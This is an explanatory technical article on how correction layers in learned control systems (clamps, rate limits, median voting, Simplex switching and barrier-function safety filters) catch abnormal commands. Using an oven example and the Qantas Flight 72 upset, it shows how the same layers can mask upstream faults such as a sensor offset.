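# Automatic correction of abnormal outputs in learned control systems, and how it can hide faults

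## What is an abnormal value in a learned control system?

A learned control system uses a trained model, usually a neural network, to operate a physical machine. The model turns measurements into commands for an actuator, the part that acts on the world, such as a motor, valve, steering rack or heating element. Engineers train these models on recorded data or by trial and error in simulation, and they cannot check every possible output in advance. They therefore commonly put a component between the model and the actuator to check each command and change any that looks implausible or dangerous.

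A component that corrects abnormal outputs can prevent an accident, but it can also hide the defect that caused the bad command, because the machine keeps working and nobody has a reason to repair it. Engineers call this masking. How much the component hides depends on the kind of bad value the model produced and where it came from.

### From sensor to plant

A sensor measures something about the machine, such as its temperature. Software combines that measurement with earlier ones, and often with readings from other sensors, into a state estimate, meaning the current best figures for position, speed, temperature or whatever else matters. The learned controller, also called the policy, maps the state estimate to a proposed command, the raw output. The correction layer receives the raw output and sends on an executed command, which may differ from it. The actuator turns the executed command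 into force or heat and so changes the plant, meaning the machine or process under control. Then the sensor measures the plant again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe the same loop in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, and point out that each action changes the observations available for the next decision.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the correction layer as a function that takes the state x and the desired input u_des and returns the actual input u_act. The function must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. Here u_des is the raw output and u_act is the executed command. An intervention occurs whenever the layer makes the two differ. Because the function also depends on x, a false measurement can cause errors in the correction layer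 as well as in the controller.

The parts of a learned control system need not share an operating system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers built for a pendulum and a small rover. The learned parts ran under a general-purpose system such as Linux, while sensing, actuation, the safety monitor and a simple backup controller ran in an isolated domain on the same chip. This isolation protects the trusted software from the untrusted software, but it does not address sensor faults, such as a thermometer that reads low.

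### A heater as the running example

A learned controller sets the power u of an oven's heater, between 0 and 100 percent. At each step the temperature T changes as follows:

T_next = T + 0.1 × (p × u − 60)

Here p is the heater's effectiveness, which is 1 when the heater is healthy and less when part of the element has burnt out. The 60 is the heat the oven loses per step, in the same units as heater power. The temperature holds steady when p × u equals 60, so a healthy heater needs u = 60. At full power, a healthy heater warms the oven by 4 degrees per step. With the heater off, the oven cools by 6 degrees per step.

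Suppose also that the target is 200 degrees and the trained model follows a simple rule. Its raw output is 60, plus 4 for each degree the reading is below 200, or minus 4 for each degree above. This example is simplified. A real oven loses more heat as it gets hotter, responds with a delay and has a noisy thermometer, and a real neural network would not follow such a simple rule exactly.

### Recognising an abnormal value

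A value is abnormal relative to some check, and the checks differ in how much information they need.

| Kind of value | What the check needs | In the heater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a number | The value alone | A zero-by-zero division while rescaling the reading |
| Out of range | The permitted limits | A raw output of 140 percent |
| Changing too fast | The previous value and a limit on the step | 60 percent, then 5 percent one step later |
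| Stale | A timestamp or counter | The controller has hung and its last command keeps arriving |
| Inconsistent with other signals | A second signal, or a model of the plant | Ten steps at full power and no rise in the reading |
| In range but unsafe in the present state | The state and a prediction | Full power just below the oven's temperature limit |
| Plausible but wrong | An independent source for the same quantity | A thermometer that always reads 5 degrees low |

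Computer arithmetic returns NaN, or "not a number", for an undefined result. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a test that rejects values above 100 or below 0 lets it through. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces NaNs in trained policies to bad normalisation (the rescaling of measurements before they enter the network).

The usual remedy for an out-of-range value is a clamp, which replaces it with the nearest permitted value. Some designers build the limit into the network. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, uses a saturating structure that guarantees the control input stays within its limits. An out-of-range alarm on such a controller can never go off, because a fault that would have produced a command of 140 percent now produces at most 100 percent, which is a valid command.

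A stale value may have been correct when the controller computed it. Nesti and colleagues note that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make its delays highly variable, so a good command can arrive too late to be useful. Logging the age of each observation helps with a slow data link but not with a stuck sensor, which sends the old number with a new timestamp. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensor faults in smart homes, notes that a stuck value can lie inside or outside the expected range.

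Rate checks and consistency checks are easy to confuse. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Barak Or (2026) argues that exceeding a platform's known limit, changing unusually fast between samples and disagreeing with a model each support a different conclusion, and that engineers should not treat them as interchangeable. Or tested this on recordings of a robot pusher, using 700 unaltered stretches and 5,250 synthetically altered ones. Each alteration changed either the positions or the commands, but not both. Or measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered stretch scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score based on how sharply the positions changed had an AUC of 0.592, compared with 0.982 for a score based on the residual, the gap between the positions and what a learned model predicted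 from the commands.

The set-up favours the residual, as Or acknowledges. Every alteration breaks the agreement between positions and commands, which is what the residual measures, and two of the six kinds of alteration leave the positions unchanged. The size of the gap therefore means little for other machines. But the gap arises because the smoothness of one signal gives no information about whether it agrees with another, and that also applies to other machines.

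A command can also pass all of these checks and still be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It breaks no rule yet because it has not hit anything, but it cannot stop in time. They distinguish the constraint set (states that break no rule now) from the safe set (states from which the controller can continue to avoid breaking any). If the oven must stay below 210 degrees, full power is harmless at 150 degrees, but at 207 it raises the temperature to 211 on the next step. Only a check that uses the current state to predict what comes next can distinguish these cases, and a safety filter does this.

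### The value that no range check catches

Now suppose the oven's thermometer reads 5 degrees low. The controller brings the reading to 200, which puts the oven at 205, and the rule then gives a raw output of exactly 60. The reading is on target, the power is what a fault-free heater needs, and no value is out of range, jumping or late.

Even a comparison with the heater equation finds nothing. Write R for the reading, so that R = T − 5. Subtracting 5 from both sides of the equation gives

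R_next = R + 0.1 × (p × u − 60)

and the false reading obeys the same law as the true temperature. A residual appears only while the offset is growing. If the sensor slips by a hundredth of a degree per step, the residual is a hundredth of a degree, which ordinary noise would swamp. (In a real oven the extra heat loss at 205 degrees would leave a faint trace in the power.) Researchers use the word "drift" both for the slow slide and for the settled offset: *Tureis* defines it as a gradual deviation, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) as a constant added to the channel. For detection the two are quite different problems.

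*Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025) includes a test in which a learned controller steers a simulated satellite with a constant gyroscope bias, so it acts on a consistently wrong attitude throughout. Human pilots can also act on wrong readings. According to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026), investigators of the January 2025 collision that killed 67 people found an instrument failure in the Army helicopter. It likely made the crew think they were flying 100 feet lower than they were, and an altitude that is wrong by 100 feet can still look plausible. The investigators counted the failure as one factor among many.

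### Where abnormal values come from

An upstream fault is a defect anywhere before the correction layer, whether in the sensor, the data path, the model or the computer. Sensors produce outliers, spikes, stuck values, excess noise and drift. Even when the inputs are sound, a network's outputs become unreliable if conditions differ from those in its training data. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a watchdog that monitors for such conditions. It is a statistical model that relates the network's internal activations to its performance in simulation, and it raises an alert when the controller operates outside the conditions its developers validated.

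Even mundane software defects can be serious. For example, a code cleanup may swap the order of two measurements sent to the network, which will process them without raising an error because both are numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a network can still train on faulty observations, so apparently slow learning may be due to a bug in the input. This makes a software defect hard to distinguish from a poorly trained policy, which is a separate cause of abnormal values.

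Hardware can corrupt a value that the software computed correctly. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family, which have no learned controller. A pitch upset that injured 22 people on a JetBlue flight prompted the announcement, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports that the autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

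Finally, an attacker may falsify the data. Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker can also corrupt the measurements that a safeguard relies on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned control of mobile-phone networks, examines whether a monitor that receives corrupted measurements can evaluate its switching condition at all.

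Very different causes can end in the same number. Under the heater rule, a raw output of 140 percent normally means a reading of 180 degrees. It could arise in any of these ways:

- The oven is at 200 and the thermometer reads 20 degrees low.
- The data link froze while the oven was warming up and still delivers the 180 from that moment.
- A code change has connected the controller to a cooler sensor near the door.
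- An intruder is sending a false 180.
- The reading is a correct 199, and the network learned badly in that region.
- The oven is at 212 and the controller correctly proposed 12 percent, but radiation flipped the top bit of the stored eight-bit number, and 12 became 140.
- Somebody opened the door, the oven really is at 180, and the rule calls for more power than the heater has.

Nothing is broken in the last case, and full power is the right response. In the bit-flip case, the oven is already too hot, and full power makes it hotter. We cannot tell from the number 140 which of these has happened. Gao and colleagues make the same observation about a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may be stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late, and we cannot tell which from the missed grasp alone.

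### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that mean much the same thing in everyday speech. They follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying a fault takes judgement.

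Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose corrosion makes the thermometer read 180 in an oven at 200. The corrosion is a fault. The thermometer has failed because it gives a wrong reading, and its failure is an external fault for the controller. The state estimate of 180 and the raw output of 140 are errors inside the heating system. If the oven overheats, the heating system has failed. A correction layer acts between these errors and the heating system's failure, so it can prevent the failure without removing the corrosion.

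Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and an error latent until something detects it. Here, a latent fault is one that is present but unnoticed, whether or not it has begun to cause errors. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that independent faults can lead to "similar errors", which the available detection mechanisms cannot tell apart. The 140 percent above is an example.

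### Correction and compensation

A control system can counteract a fault without any correction layer. If the heater's effectiveness falls to p = 0.8 while the power is at 60 percent, the oven cools by 1.2 degrees in the first step, and the rule raises the raw output in response to the lower reading. The output settles at 75 percent, where the effective power is again 60 percent (0.8 × 75 = 60), with the oven at 196.25 degrees. A controller that also accumulated its past errors would settle at the same 75 percent but bring the oven back to 200 degrees. This is ordinary feedback compensation. The raw output and the executed command are equal at every step, so the number of interventions is zero. When a clamp reduces 140 to 100, by contrast, the computer holds two different values, and a logger can record both.

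The weak heater is also not an upstream fault, because the defect comes after the correction layer. The executed command is sound, but the heater produces too little heat. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) models damaged thrusters on a floating robot in nearly the same way, as a scale factor times the command plus an offset. The trained policy itself adapts to the damage, so this is also compensation.

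Some designs fall between a correction layer and ordinary feedback control. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) leaves a trained policy frozen and adds a second controller whose output counteracts faults that neither component has labels for. The second controller sits where a correction layer would, changing the command after the policy has produced it, but it works as feedback and may alter commands that no check would have flagged as abnormal. The intervention count could therefore be high even when the policy has done nothing wrong.

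## How do limits and substituted values work?

The simplest corrections need no model of the plant. They use the proposed value, previous values, a clock and sometimes a duplicate channel. Engineers apply them to both sensor readings and commands. In the oven example, each step lasts one second.

### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp on the heater's power is

executed = min(max(raw, 0), 100)

A clamp with limits of 0 and 100 turns 130 into 100 and −12 into 0, and leaves everything in between unchanged. This works if an out-of-range value is in the right direction but too extreme, which is often the case. For example, in a cold oven at 65 degrees, the heater rule gives 60 + 4 × 135 = 600 percent, and the clamp reduces this to 100 percent, the most the heater can deliver.

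Now suppose the oven is at 200 degrees, where the right power is 60, and a computer fault corrupts the output to 600. The clamp again sends 100. That protects the heater from an impossible command, but the oven still gets full power and warms by 4 degrees in the next second. A cold oven would receive the same command.

A rate limit restricts how far the command may move in one step:

executed = previous + min(max(target − previous, −r), r)

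Here target is the clamped value, previous is the last executed command and r is the largest permitted change. With r = 5 points a second, power takes 8 seconds to climb from 60 to 100. A one-second glitch raises the power only to 65 and the temperature by half a degree. If the output stays at 600, however, the power still reaches 100. With the rate limit, the oven passes its 210-degree limit in the sixth second instead of the third.

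The rate limit is designed for correct commands that change slowly, and it does harm when they need to change quickly. When a fault-free oven warms from 150 degrees at full power with only the clamp in place, the rule cuts the power quickly above 190 degrees and the oven approaches 200 without overshooting. With the rate limit added, the power can fall by only 5 points a second, and the oven overshoots to 208. Designers can let an oven's power fall faster than it rises because less heat is safer, but a steering rack has no safer direction in which to allow faster changes.

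### Rejecting a value and substituting another

NaN has no nearest permitted value, so the result of clamping it depends on how the programmer wrote the clamp. A clamp built from if-tests lets NaN through, as a range test does. C's fmin and fmax functions ignore a NaN and return their other argument, so with them the formula above gives 0 and the heater switches off. Reversing the order to max(min(raw, 100), 0) gives the same results for ordinary numbers, but it turns NaN into 100 and the heater goes to full power.

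It is safer to test first whether the value is a finite number and to reject it if not. The actuator still needs a command, so the layer has to supply one. It can hold the last good value:

```
if is_finite(raw):
    executed = raw
    last_good = raw
else:
    executed = last_good
```

Holding a command works only if the right command changes little while the fault lasts. Holding 60 percent is harmless when the oven is steady at 200 degrees, but holding 100 percent during warm-up from 150 degrees brings the oven to 210 in 15 seconds. Designers therefore limit how long a value can be held.

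The layer can then fall back on a fixed default, which assumes that one command is acceptable in every state. Zero power is acceptable for the oven but would make a drone fall. Default sensor readings cause a different problem because they can look like measurements. If the software replaces a missing temperature with 0, the heater rule gives 860 percent and the clamp limits this to full power, even though the oven may already be hot. A validity flag stored with the number prevents this, as long as the controller uses it. The records need the same flag.

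Holding a value can also make the software reject good readings. Suppose it rejects any reading more than 5 degrees from the last one it accepted, and the oven is warming by 4 degrees a second. It accepts 150 and then loses one reading. The next reading, 158, is 8 degrees from the held 150, so the software rejects it, and it rejects 162 and 166 as well. The controller keeps receiving 150 and the heater stays at full power. The designer can fix this by widening the 5-degree limit as time passes, or by having the software accept the next reading unconditionally once the hold has expired. But unconditional acceptance can let in a faulty reading, as Airbus discovered with the A330.

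### Medians and votes

With three channels measuring the same thing, the software can take the middle value:

median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))

If three thermometers read 199, 200 and 340, the median is 200, while the mean is about 246. The median always stays within the range of the two good readings, however far off the third is. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether a valve is open, a majority vote also excludes a single bad value. Comparing only two channels can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong.

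The median is reliable only when no more than one channel is wrong at a time. If two of three thermometers sit near a draughty door and both read 180, the median is 180, and the software may discard the correct reading of 200 as an outlier.

### Why the order of checks matters

Running the same checks in a different order can produce a different command. The test for finite numbers has to come before the rate limit, because the rate limit stores its last output. If that output is NaN, adding or subtracting anything gives NaN again, so a single bad value can disable the heater until somebody restarts the software.

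Rejection also has to come before the clamp. Suppose the designer decides that anything above 300 percent must be corrupt and that the layer should hold the last good value instead. If the clamp runs first, 600 becomes 100 and the rejection rule never fires. If rejection runs first, the layer holds 60, which is correct at 200 degrees. (The same rule would stop a cold oven from ever starting, since 600 is a legitimate output at 65 degrees. A fixed threshold cannot separate the two cases.)

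The clamp should come before the rate limit. If the rate limit comes first and works from its previous unclamped output, that output keeps rising past 100. After 20 seconds with the input stuck at 600, the output reaches 160. Once the fault clears, the output takes another 12 seconds to fall back to 100, and the heater stays at full power throughout.

An emergency default may need to bypass the rate limit. If the layer commands zero power while the heater is at 100, a limit of 5 points a second lets the oven heat up another 14 degrees before it starts to cool.

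### Integrator windup

Suppose the heater rule also accumulates past errors, adding 0.1 points of power per second for each degree of shortfall. Someone opens the door, and the oven stays at 180 degrees for 60 seconds even at full power. The accumulated shortfall is 20 × 60 = 1,200, which adds 120 points. The raw output is then 260 percent, while the executed command is 100 percent.

After the door closes, the oven warms to 200 degrees, but the accumulated term alone still exceeds 100 points, so the heater stays at full power well past the target and the oven peaks above 227 degrees. Engineers call this integrator windup. No part had failed, but the controller kept accumulating error because it received no signal that the clamp had cut its command.

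The standard remedy, anti-windup, is to feed the executed command back to the controller. The simplest version stops the accumulation while the clamp is active, and in this example it keeps the overshoot below half a degree. Another version, back-calculation, adjusts the accumulated term I by the size of the correction:

I_next = I + k_i × error + k_b × (executed − raw)

Here k_i sets how fast error accumulates, and k_b sets how fast the correction reduces it. When the executed and raw values are equal, the last term is zero. Rate limits and held values can also cause windup, and the same feedback helps in those cases.

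A network that maps the current reading straight to a command has no memory, so it cannot wind up. A network can wind up if it has internal memory or if it receives accumulated error or its own previous command as an input. If the software feeds back the raw command instead of the limited one, the network computes its next command as though the heater had delivered 260 percent.

### Qantas Flight 72

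On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose-down twice without a command from the pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both events to faulty data from one unit and a rule for holding the last good value. The software was conventional, with no learned controller, and it was correcting sensor inputs rather than outputs.

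The sensors measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large, so the flight control computers lower the nose when the measured angle gets too high. Three air data units each supplied a value. For most measurements the computers used the median of the three, but Airbus did not use it for angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can be wrong in the same way.

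The computers therefore used the average of values 1 and 2, and kept all three for comparison. They applied these rules:

- A rate limit applied to the average.
- If value 1 or 2 differed from the median of all three by more than a threshold, the computers used the last valid input for 1.2 seconds and ignored the current values.
- If any value stayed beyond the threshold for more than 1 second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
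- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers took the average of the current values for one sample, with no rate limit and no new comparison to start another hold. Normal processing then resumed.

Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use a remembered angle while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take in a fresh value before starting another hold. The preliminary design, which came from the A320, had no hold. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus added the hold when it redesigned the algorithm to fix this problem, and the redesign introduced the weakness.

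The rules handled a sudden lasting offset, a runaway value and a single spike. They failed with two spikes if the first started a hold but ended within a second, and the second was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Because the first spike ended so soon, the computers did not reject the unit, and they then accepted the second spike as valid.

On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes two minutes before the first pitch-down. The true angle was about 2 degrees, and most of the recorded spikes were 50.625 degrees. In binary, that number matches the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but could not establish what triggered this. The recorders captured more than 40 spikes, and the computers filtered out almost all of them. Then a spike coincided with the end of a hold, and the computers'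 input jumped in one sample from 2.3 degrees to about 26, the average of 2.3 and 50.6.

Two of the other corrections, the rate limit and the averaging, made things worse. After the spike ended, the rate limit brought the input down only gradually. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect. The averaging hid how extreme the spike was. The software would have switched off one of the two protective functions pushing the nose down if the input had exceeded 30 degrees. The spike was far above that limit, but its average with a healthy value was below it.

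The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet before the crew returned it to its altitude. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened. Most of the people who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

The aircraft pitched down again even though it had duplicate flight control computers. Each computer had two channels that ran the same calculation and compared results. The channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, so their results differed during the first pitch-down, and control passed to another computer. That computer used the same algorithm and data from the same faulty unit, and it commanded a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

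A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and the ATSB knew of no other case. One event in that time gives a rate below 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, within the range that the certification guidance allowed for an effect of this severity. But the rate is low mainly because the air data unit rarely failed in this way. It is known to have done so on three flights, and people were injured on one of them. On another, in December 2008, the crew had new instructions from Airbus and switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds.

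The remaining case, in September 2006, involved the same aircraft and the same unit as Flight 72. The spikes continued for about half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. The unit stayed in use, and the ATSB judged that its fault history had not been unusual enough to justify closer examination.

Airbus had considered a runaway value and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that the algorithm could withstand any failure of one unit. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes in its failure analysis. The ATSB thought that systematically checking all types of input in every mode of the algorithm, especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have exposed the problem. It also named features that would have prevented or reduced the upset, including range checks or rate limits on each of the three values before averaging.

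The redesigned algorithm still averages values 1 and 2, but no longer uses the 1.2-second hold. The computers now also check each value for oscillation, and reject the unit's air data for the rest of the flight if they find a problem. Airbus also reviewed its treatment of other measurements, examining how large, long and frequent spikes would have to be to affect the flight path.

### From sensor readings to model outputs

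The weakness in the hold would be just as dangerous after a neural network as before one. Suppose a correction layer rejects an implausible heater command, holds the last good one for 3 seconds and then accepts the next command unconditionally. If the network produces a bad command every 3 seconds, the layer accepts every other one. A test with isolated glitches would never reveal this. The ATSB's advice about transitions is easier to follow here than for a whole flight control system, because a layer made of clamps, timers and comparisons is small enough to test with many patterns of bad input, even when the network in front of it is not.

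Other parts of the aircraft's scheme rely on assumptions that hold for measurements but may fail for commands. An angle of attack has a true value, and physics limits how fast it can change. But a correct command can jump from one end of its range to the other, as when a car has to brake for a child, so a jump in a command is weaker evidence of a fault than a jump in a measurement.

Voting is also less informative. Three copies of one network give the same answer to the same input, right or wrong, so comparing them can detect hardware faults but not mistakes learned in training. Separately trained networks may differ, but they can share mistakes if they learned from the same data. They can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Say a car is heading for an obstacle. One network proposes swerving left at 30 miles per hour, another swerving right at 30, and a third going straight and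 braking to a stop. Taking the median of steering and speed separately gives straight ahead at 30, which none of the networks proposed and which hits the obstacle. Both values are within range, so a safety filter is needed to catch the error.

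## How does a safety filter choose a different command?

A safety filter passes on the raw output if its model of the plant predicts an acceptable result. Otherwise it replaces the command. Different designs do this by handing control to a backup controller, searching for the nearest command that meets a safety condition, or requiring every command to leave a safe plan available. None of this depends on how the learned controller works, so engineers can put a filter around a neural network that nobody can verify. It also means the filter treats a bad command the same way whatever caused it.

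Suppose the oven now dries parts that spoil above 90 degrees. In a one-second step, 95 percent power still raises the temperature by 3.5 degrees, and zero power still lowers it by 6. The learned controller keeps commanding 95 percent.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller with a backup controller simple enough to verify and a decision module that picks one of them. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, gives the example of a rover whose backup controller only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a_max, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2 × a_max) to stop. For example, a rover moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres. The backup can prevent a collision if it takes over while the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states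 that meet this condition form the recoverable region.

At each step, the decision module predicts the state that the raw output would produce. If that state lies in the recoverable region, the module sends the raw output to the actuator. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. The module must predict one step ahead because the backup is guaranteed to work only while the rover is inside the region. When the plant's behavior is uncertain, the module can compute every state the plant might reach in the next step. A cruder method shrinks the region by the furthest the plant could move in one step and switches to the backup whenever the present state is outside the smaller region, even if the proposed command is harmless.

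For the oven, the backup controller can turn the heater off. Every temperature up to 90 degrees is recoverable, because the oven starts to cool at once. At 80 degrees the module accepts a 95 percent heater command, and the oven warms to 83.5 and then to 87. A third step at 95 percent would bring it to 90.5, so the backup turns the heater off and the oven drops to 81. If the learned controller regains control immediately, the cycle repeats. The oven swings between about 81 and 90 degrees while the heater switches between 95 percent and zero. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators.

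In the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned controller when a simulation of it and the plant predicts no further switch for a set number of steps. This prevents rapid switching between the two controllers, but it can hurt performance when the learned controller is persistently bad. If the simulation covers ten steps, the oven has to cool to about 51 degrees before the learned controller regains control.

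Switching can also protect a machine with a human at the controls. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's state and a model of the recovery, but no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

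### Projecting onto the allowed commands

Switching discards the raw output even when a small change would be enough. Projection instead finds the nearest command that satisfies a safety condition. Engineers often write the condition with a control barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and so measures the remaining margin. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the problem for a controller that acts in discrete steps. In the notation used earlier, it is

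u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖

subject to h(f(x, u)) ≥ α × h(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the present state, here the temperature T.
- u_des is the raw output and u_act is the executed command.
- u is a candidate command, and U is the set of commands the actuator can carry out, here 0 to 100 percent.
- ‖u − u_des‖ is the size of the change to the raw output.
- f(x, u) is the plant model's prediction of the next state, here T + 0.1 × (u − 60).
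- h is the barrier function, here 90 − T.
- α is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It sets the fraction of the margin that must remain after the step.

Let the oven be at 80 degrees and let the margin shrink by at most 20 percent a step, so α is 0.8. The margin is 10 degrees, and at least 8 must remain. The temperature may therefore rise by at most 2 degrees:

0.1 × (u − 60) ≤ 2, so u ≤ 80

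At 80 degrees, the filter cuts the raw output from 95 percent to 80 percent. The limit at temperature T is 60 + 2 × (90 − T) percent. Below 70 degrees the limit exceeds 100 percent, so the filter changes nothing. At 90 degrees the limit is 60 percent, the power that holds the temperature steady. If the controller keeps outputting 95 percent, the margin below 90 degrees shrinks from 10 degrees to 8, 6.4, 5.12 and so on. The oven approaches 90 degrees without crossing it and without the swings that switching produced.

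With α at 0.95, the limit at 80 degrees would be 65 percent. With α at 0.5, the filter would have let 95 percent through, and the oven would still have stayed below 90 degrees. An intervention therefore shows only that the raw output broke a rule whose strictness was chosen, not that it was about to cause damage. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* that fixed, hand-tuned settings of this kind often make a filter too cautious for the controller it protects.

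Zhao and colleagues work in continuous time, with a plant that obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Here f(x) is the rate at which the state changes with no command, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u in U

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) × u ≥ −ω × h(x)

L_f h(x) is the margin's rate of change when the command is zero, and L_g h(x) is how much each unit of command changes that rate. The positive number ω sets how fast the margin may shrink. Zhao and colleagues also allow more general functions of h in place of ω × h. With the heater off, the oven's margin grows by 6 degrees a second, and each point of power reduces that by 0.1. With ω = 0.2, the condition is 6 − 0.1u ≥ −0.2 × (90 − T), which gives the same limit as before. Because u appears only linearly in the constraint, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves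 quickly.

The barrier function must be valid, meaning that in every safe state at least one available command satisfies the condition. For the oven, the distance to the temperature limit is enough, because cutting the power stops the rise at once. A vehicle keeps moving after it starts to brake, so its barrier function must also account for speed. Hobbs and colleagues derive one for a vehicle that approaches a wall and can decelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The function is 2d − v², where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed towards it. For a vehicle 2 metres away at 3 metres per second, the value is 4 − 9 = −5, and a negative value means it cannot stop in time. Such a formula is usually hard to find for complex machines.

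### Checking for a safe continuation

A predictive filter simulates the proposed command followed by a plan for staying safe, and accepts the command only if the whole simulation stays within the limits. This means it does not need a formula for every safe state.

Suppose the heater takes three seconds to respond to a command, and the last three commands were all 95. At 80 degrees, those commands will bring the oven to 90.5 whatever the filter does next. A check that ignored the delay would predict 83.5 and accept another 95. A predictive filter simulates the pending commands, then the proposed one, then zero power. At 76 degrees, the pending commands lead to 86.5 and another 95 leads to exactly 90, so the filter accepts it. At 78 degrees, the pending commands lead to 88.5, so the filter accepts at most 75.

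Chen, Chee and colleagues, in *Safety Filter Design for Neural Network Systems via Convex Optimization*, write the problem as a search over a sequence of N commands. In slightly simplified notation, it is

minimise ‖u_0 − u_des‖² over u_0, u_1, …, u_(N−1)

subject to x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t, with x_t in X and u_t in U

Here x_0 is the present state, x_t is the predicted state after t steps, and X is the set of permitted states. The disturbance w_t covers model errors and outside influences, and the constraints must hold for every disturbance in an assumed range. The filter sends only u_0, then solves the problem again from the next state. The objective does not include the later commands, because they serve only to show that a safe continuation exists.

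A plan can be safe for N steps and still leave the plant about to become unsafe. Designers therefore often require the plan to end in a backup set, a set of safe states in which the plant can remain indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a vehicle at rest, an aeroplane circling in clear air and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. Chen and colleagues do not assume that such a set is available, so their filter certifies safety only for the next N steps.

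*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a predictive filter for robot arms working near people. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter plans a short piece of the intended motion followed by a stop along the same path. It calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be in that time and checks whether harmful contact is possible. If it isn't, the arm carries out the intended piece. Otherwise, the arm carries out the last stop that passed the check. A checked stop is always available as long as the arm starts in a safe state.

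On a real arm, the learned controllers without the filter violated the safety constraints in 56 percent of time steps, averaged over the tasks. With the filter there were no violations. The arm completed its tasks about equally often, in 79 percent of trials without the filter and 80 percent with it.

### A thermometer that reads 5 degrees low

All of these calculations start from the present state. Suppose the barrier rule applies as before and the oven is at 80 degrees, but the thermometer reads 75. The margin then appears to be 15 degrees, so the filter allows a rise of 3 degrees and permits power up to 90 percent instead of 80.

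If the controller keeps outputting 95, the true temperature passes 90 on the fifth step, when the reading is about 85. After 20 steps the reading is 89.8 and the true temperature is 94.8. They approach 90 and 95 respectively, so every recorded temperature is below the limit, and every executed command satisfies the rule. The filter intervenes at every step, but it would do the same in an oven without the fault and with the same controller, so counting interventions doesn't help detect the fault. As before, a constant offset also leaves no residual.

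A filter that uses the same faulty sensor as the controller acts on the same wrong readings. With the same thermometer, switching and prediction can also let the oven reach 95 while the reading stays at 90. If the filter had its own accurate thermometer, it would cut the power to 80 at the start, whatever the controller's thermometer read.

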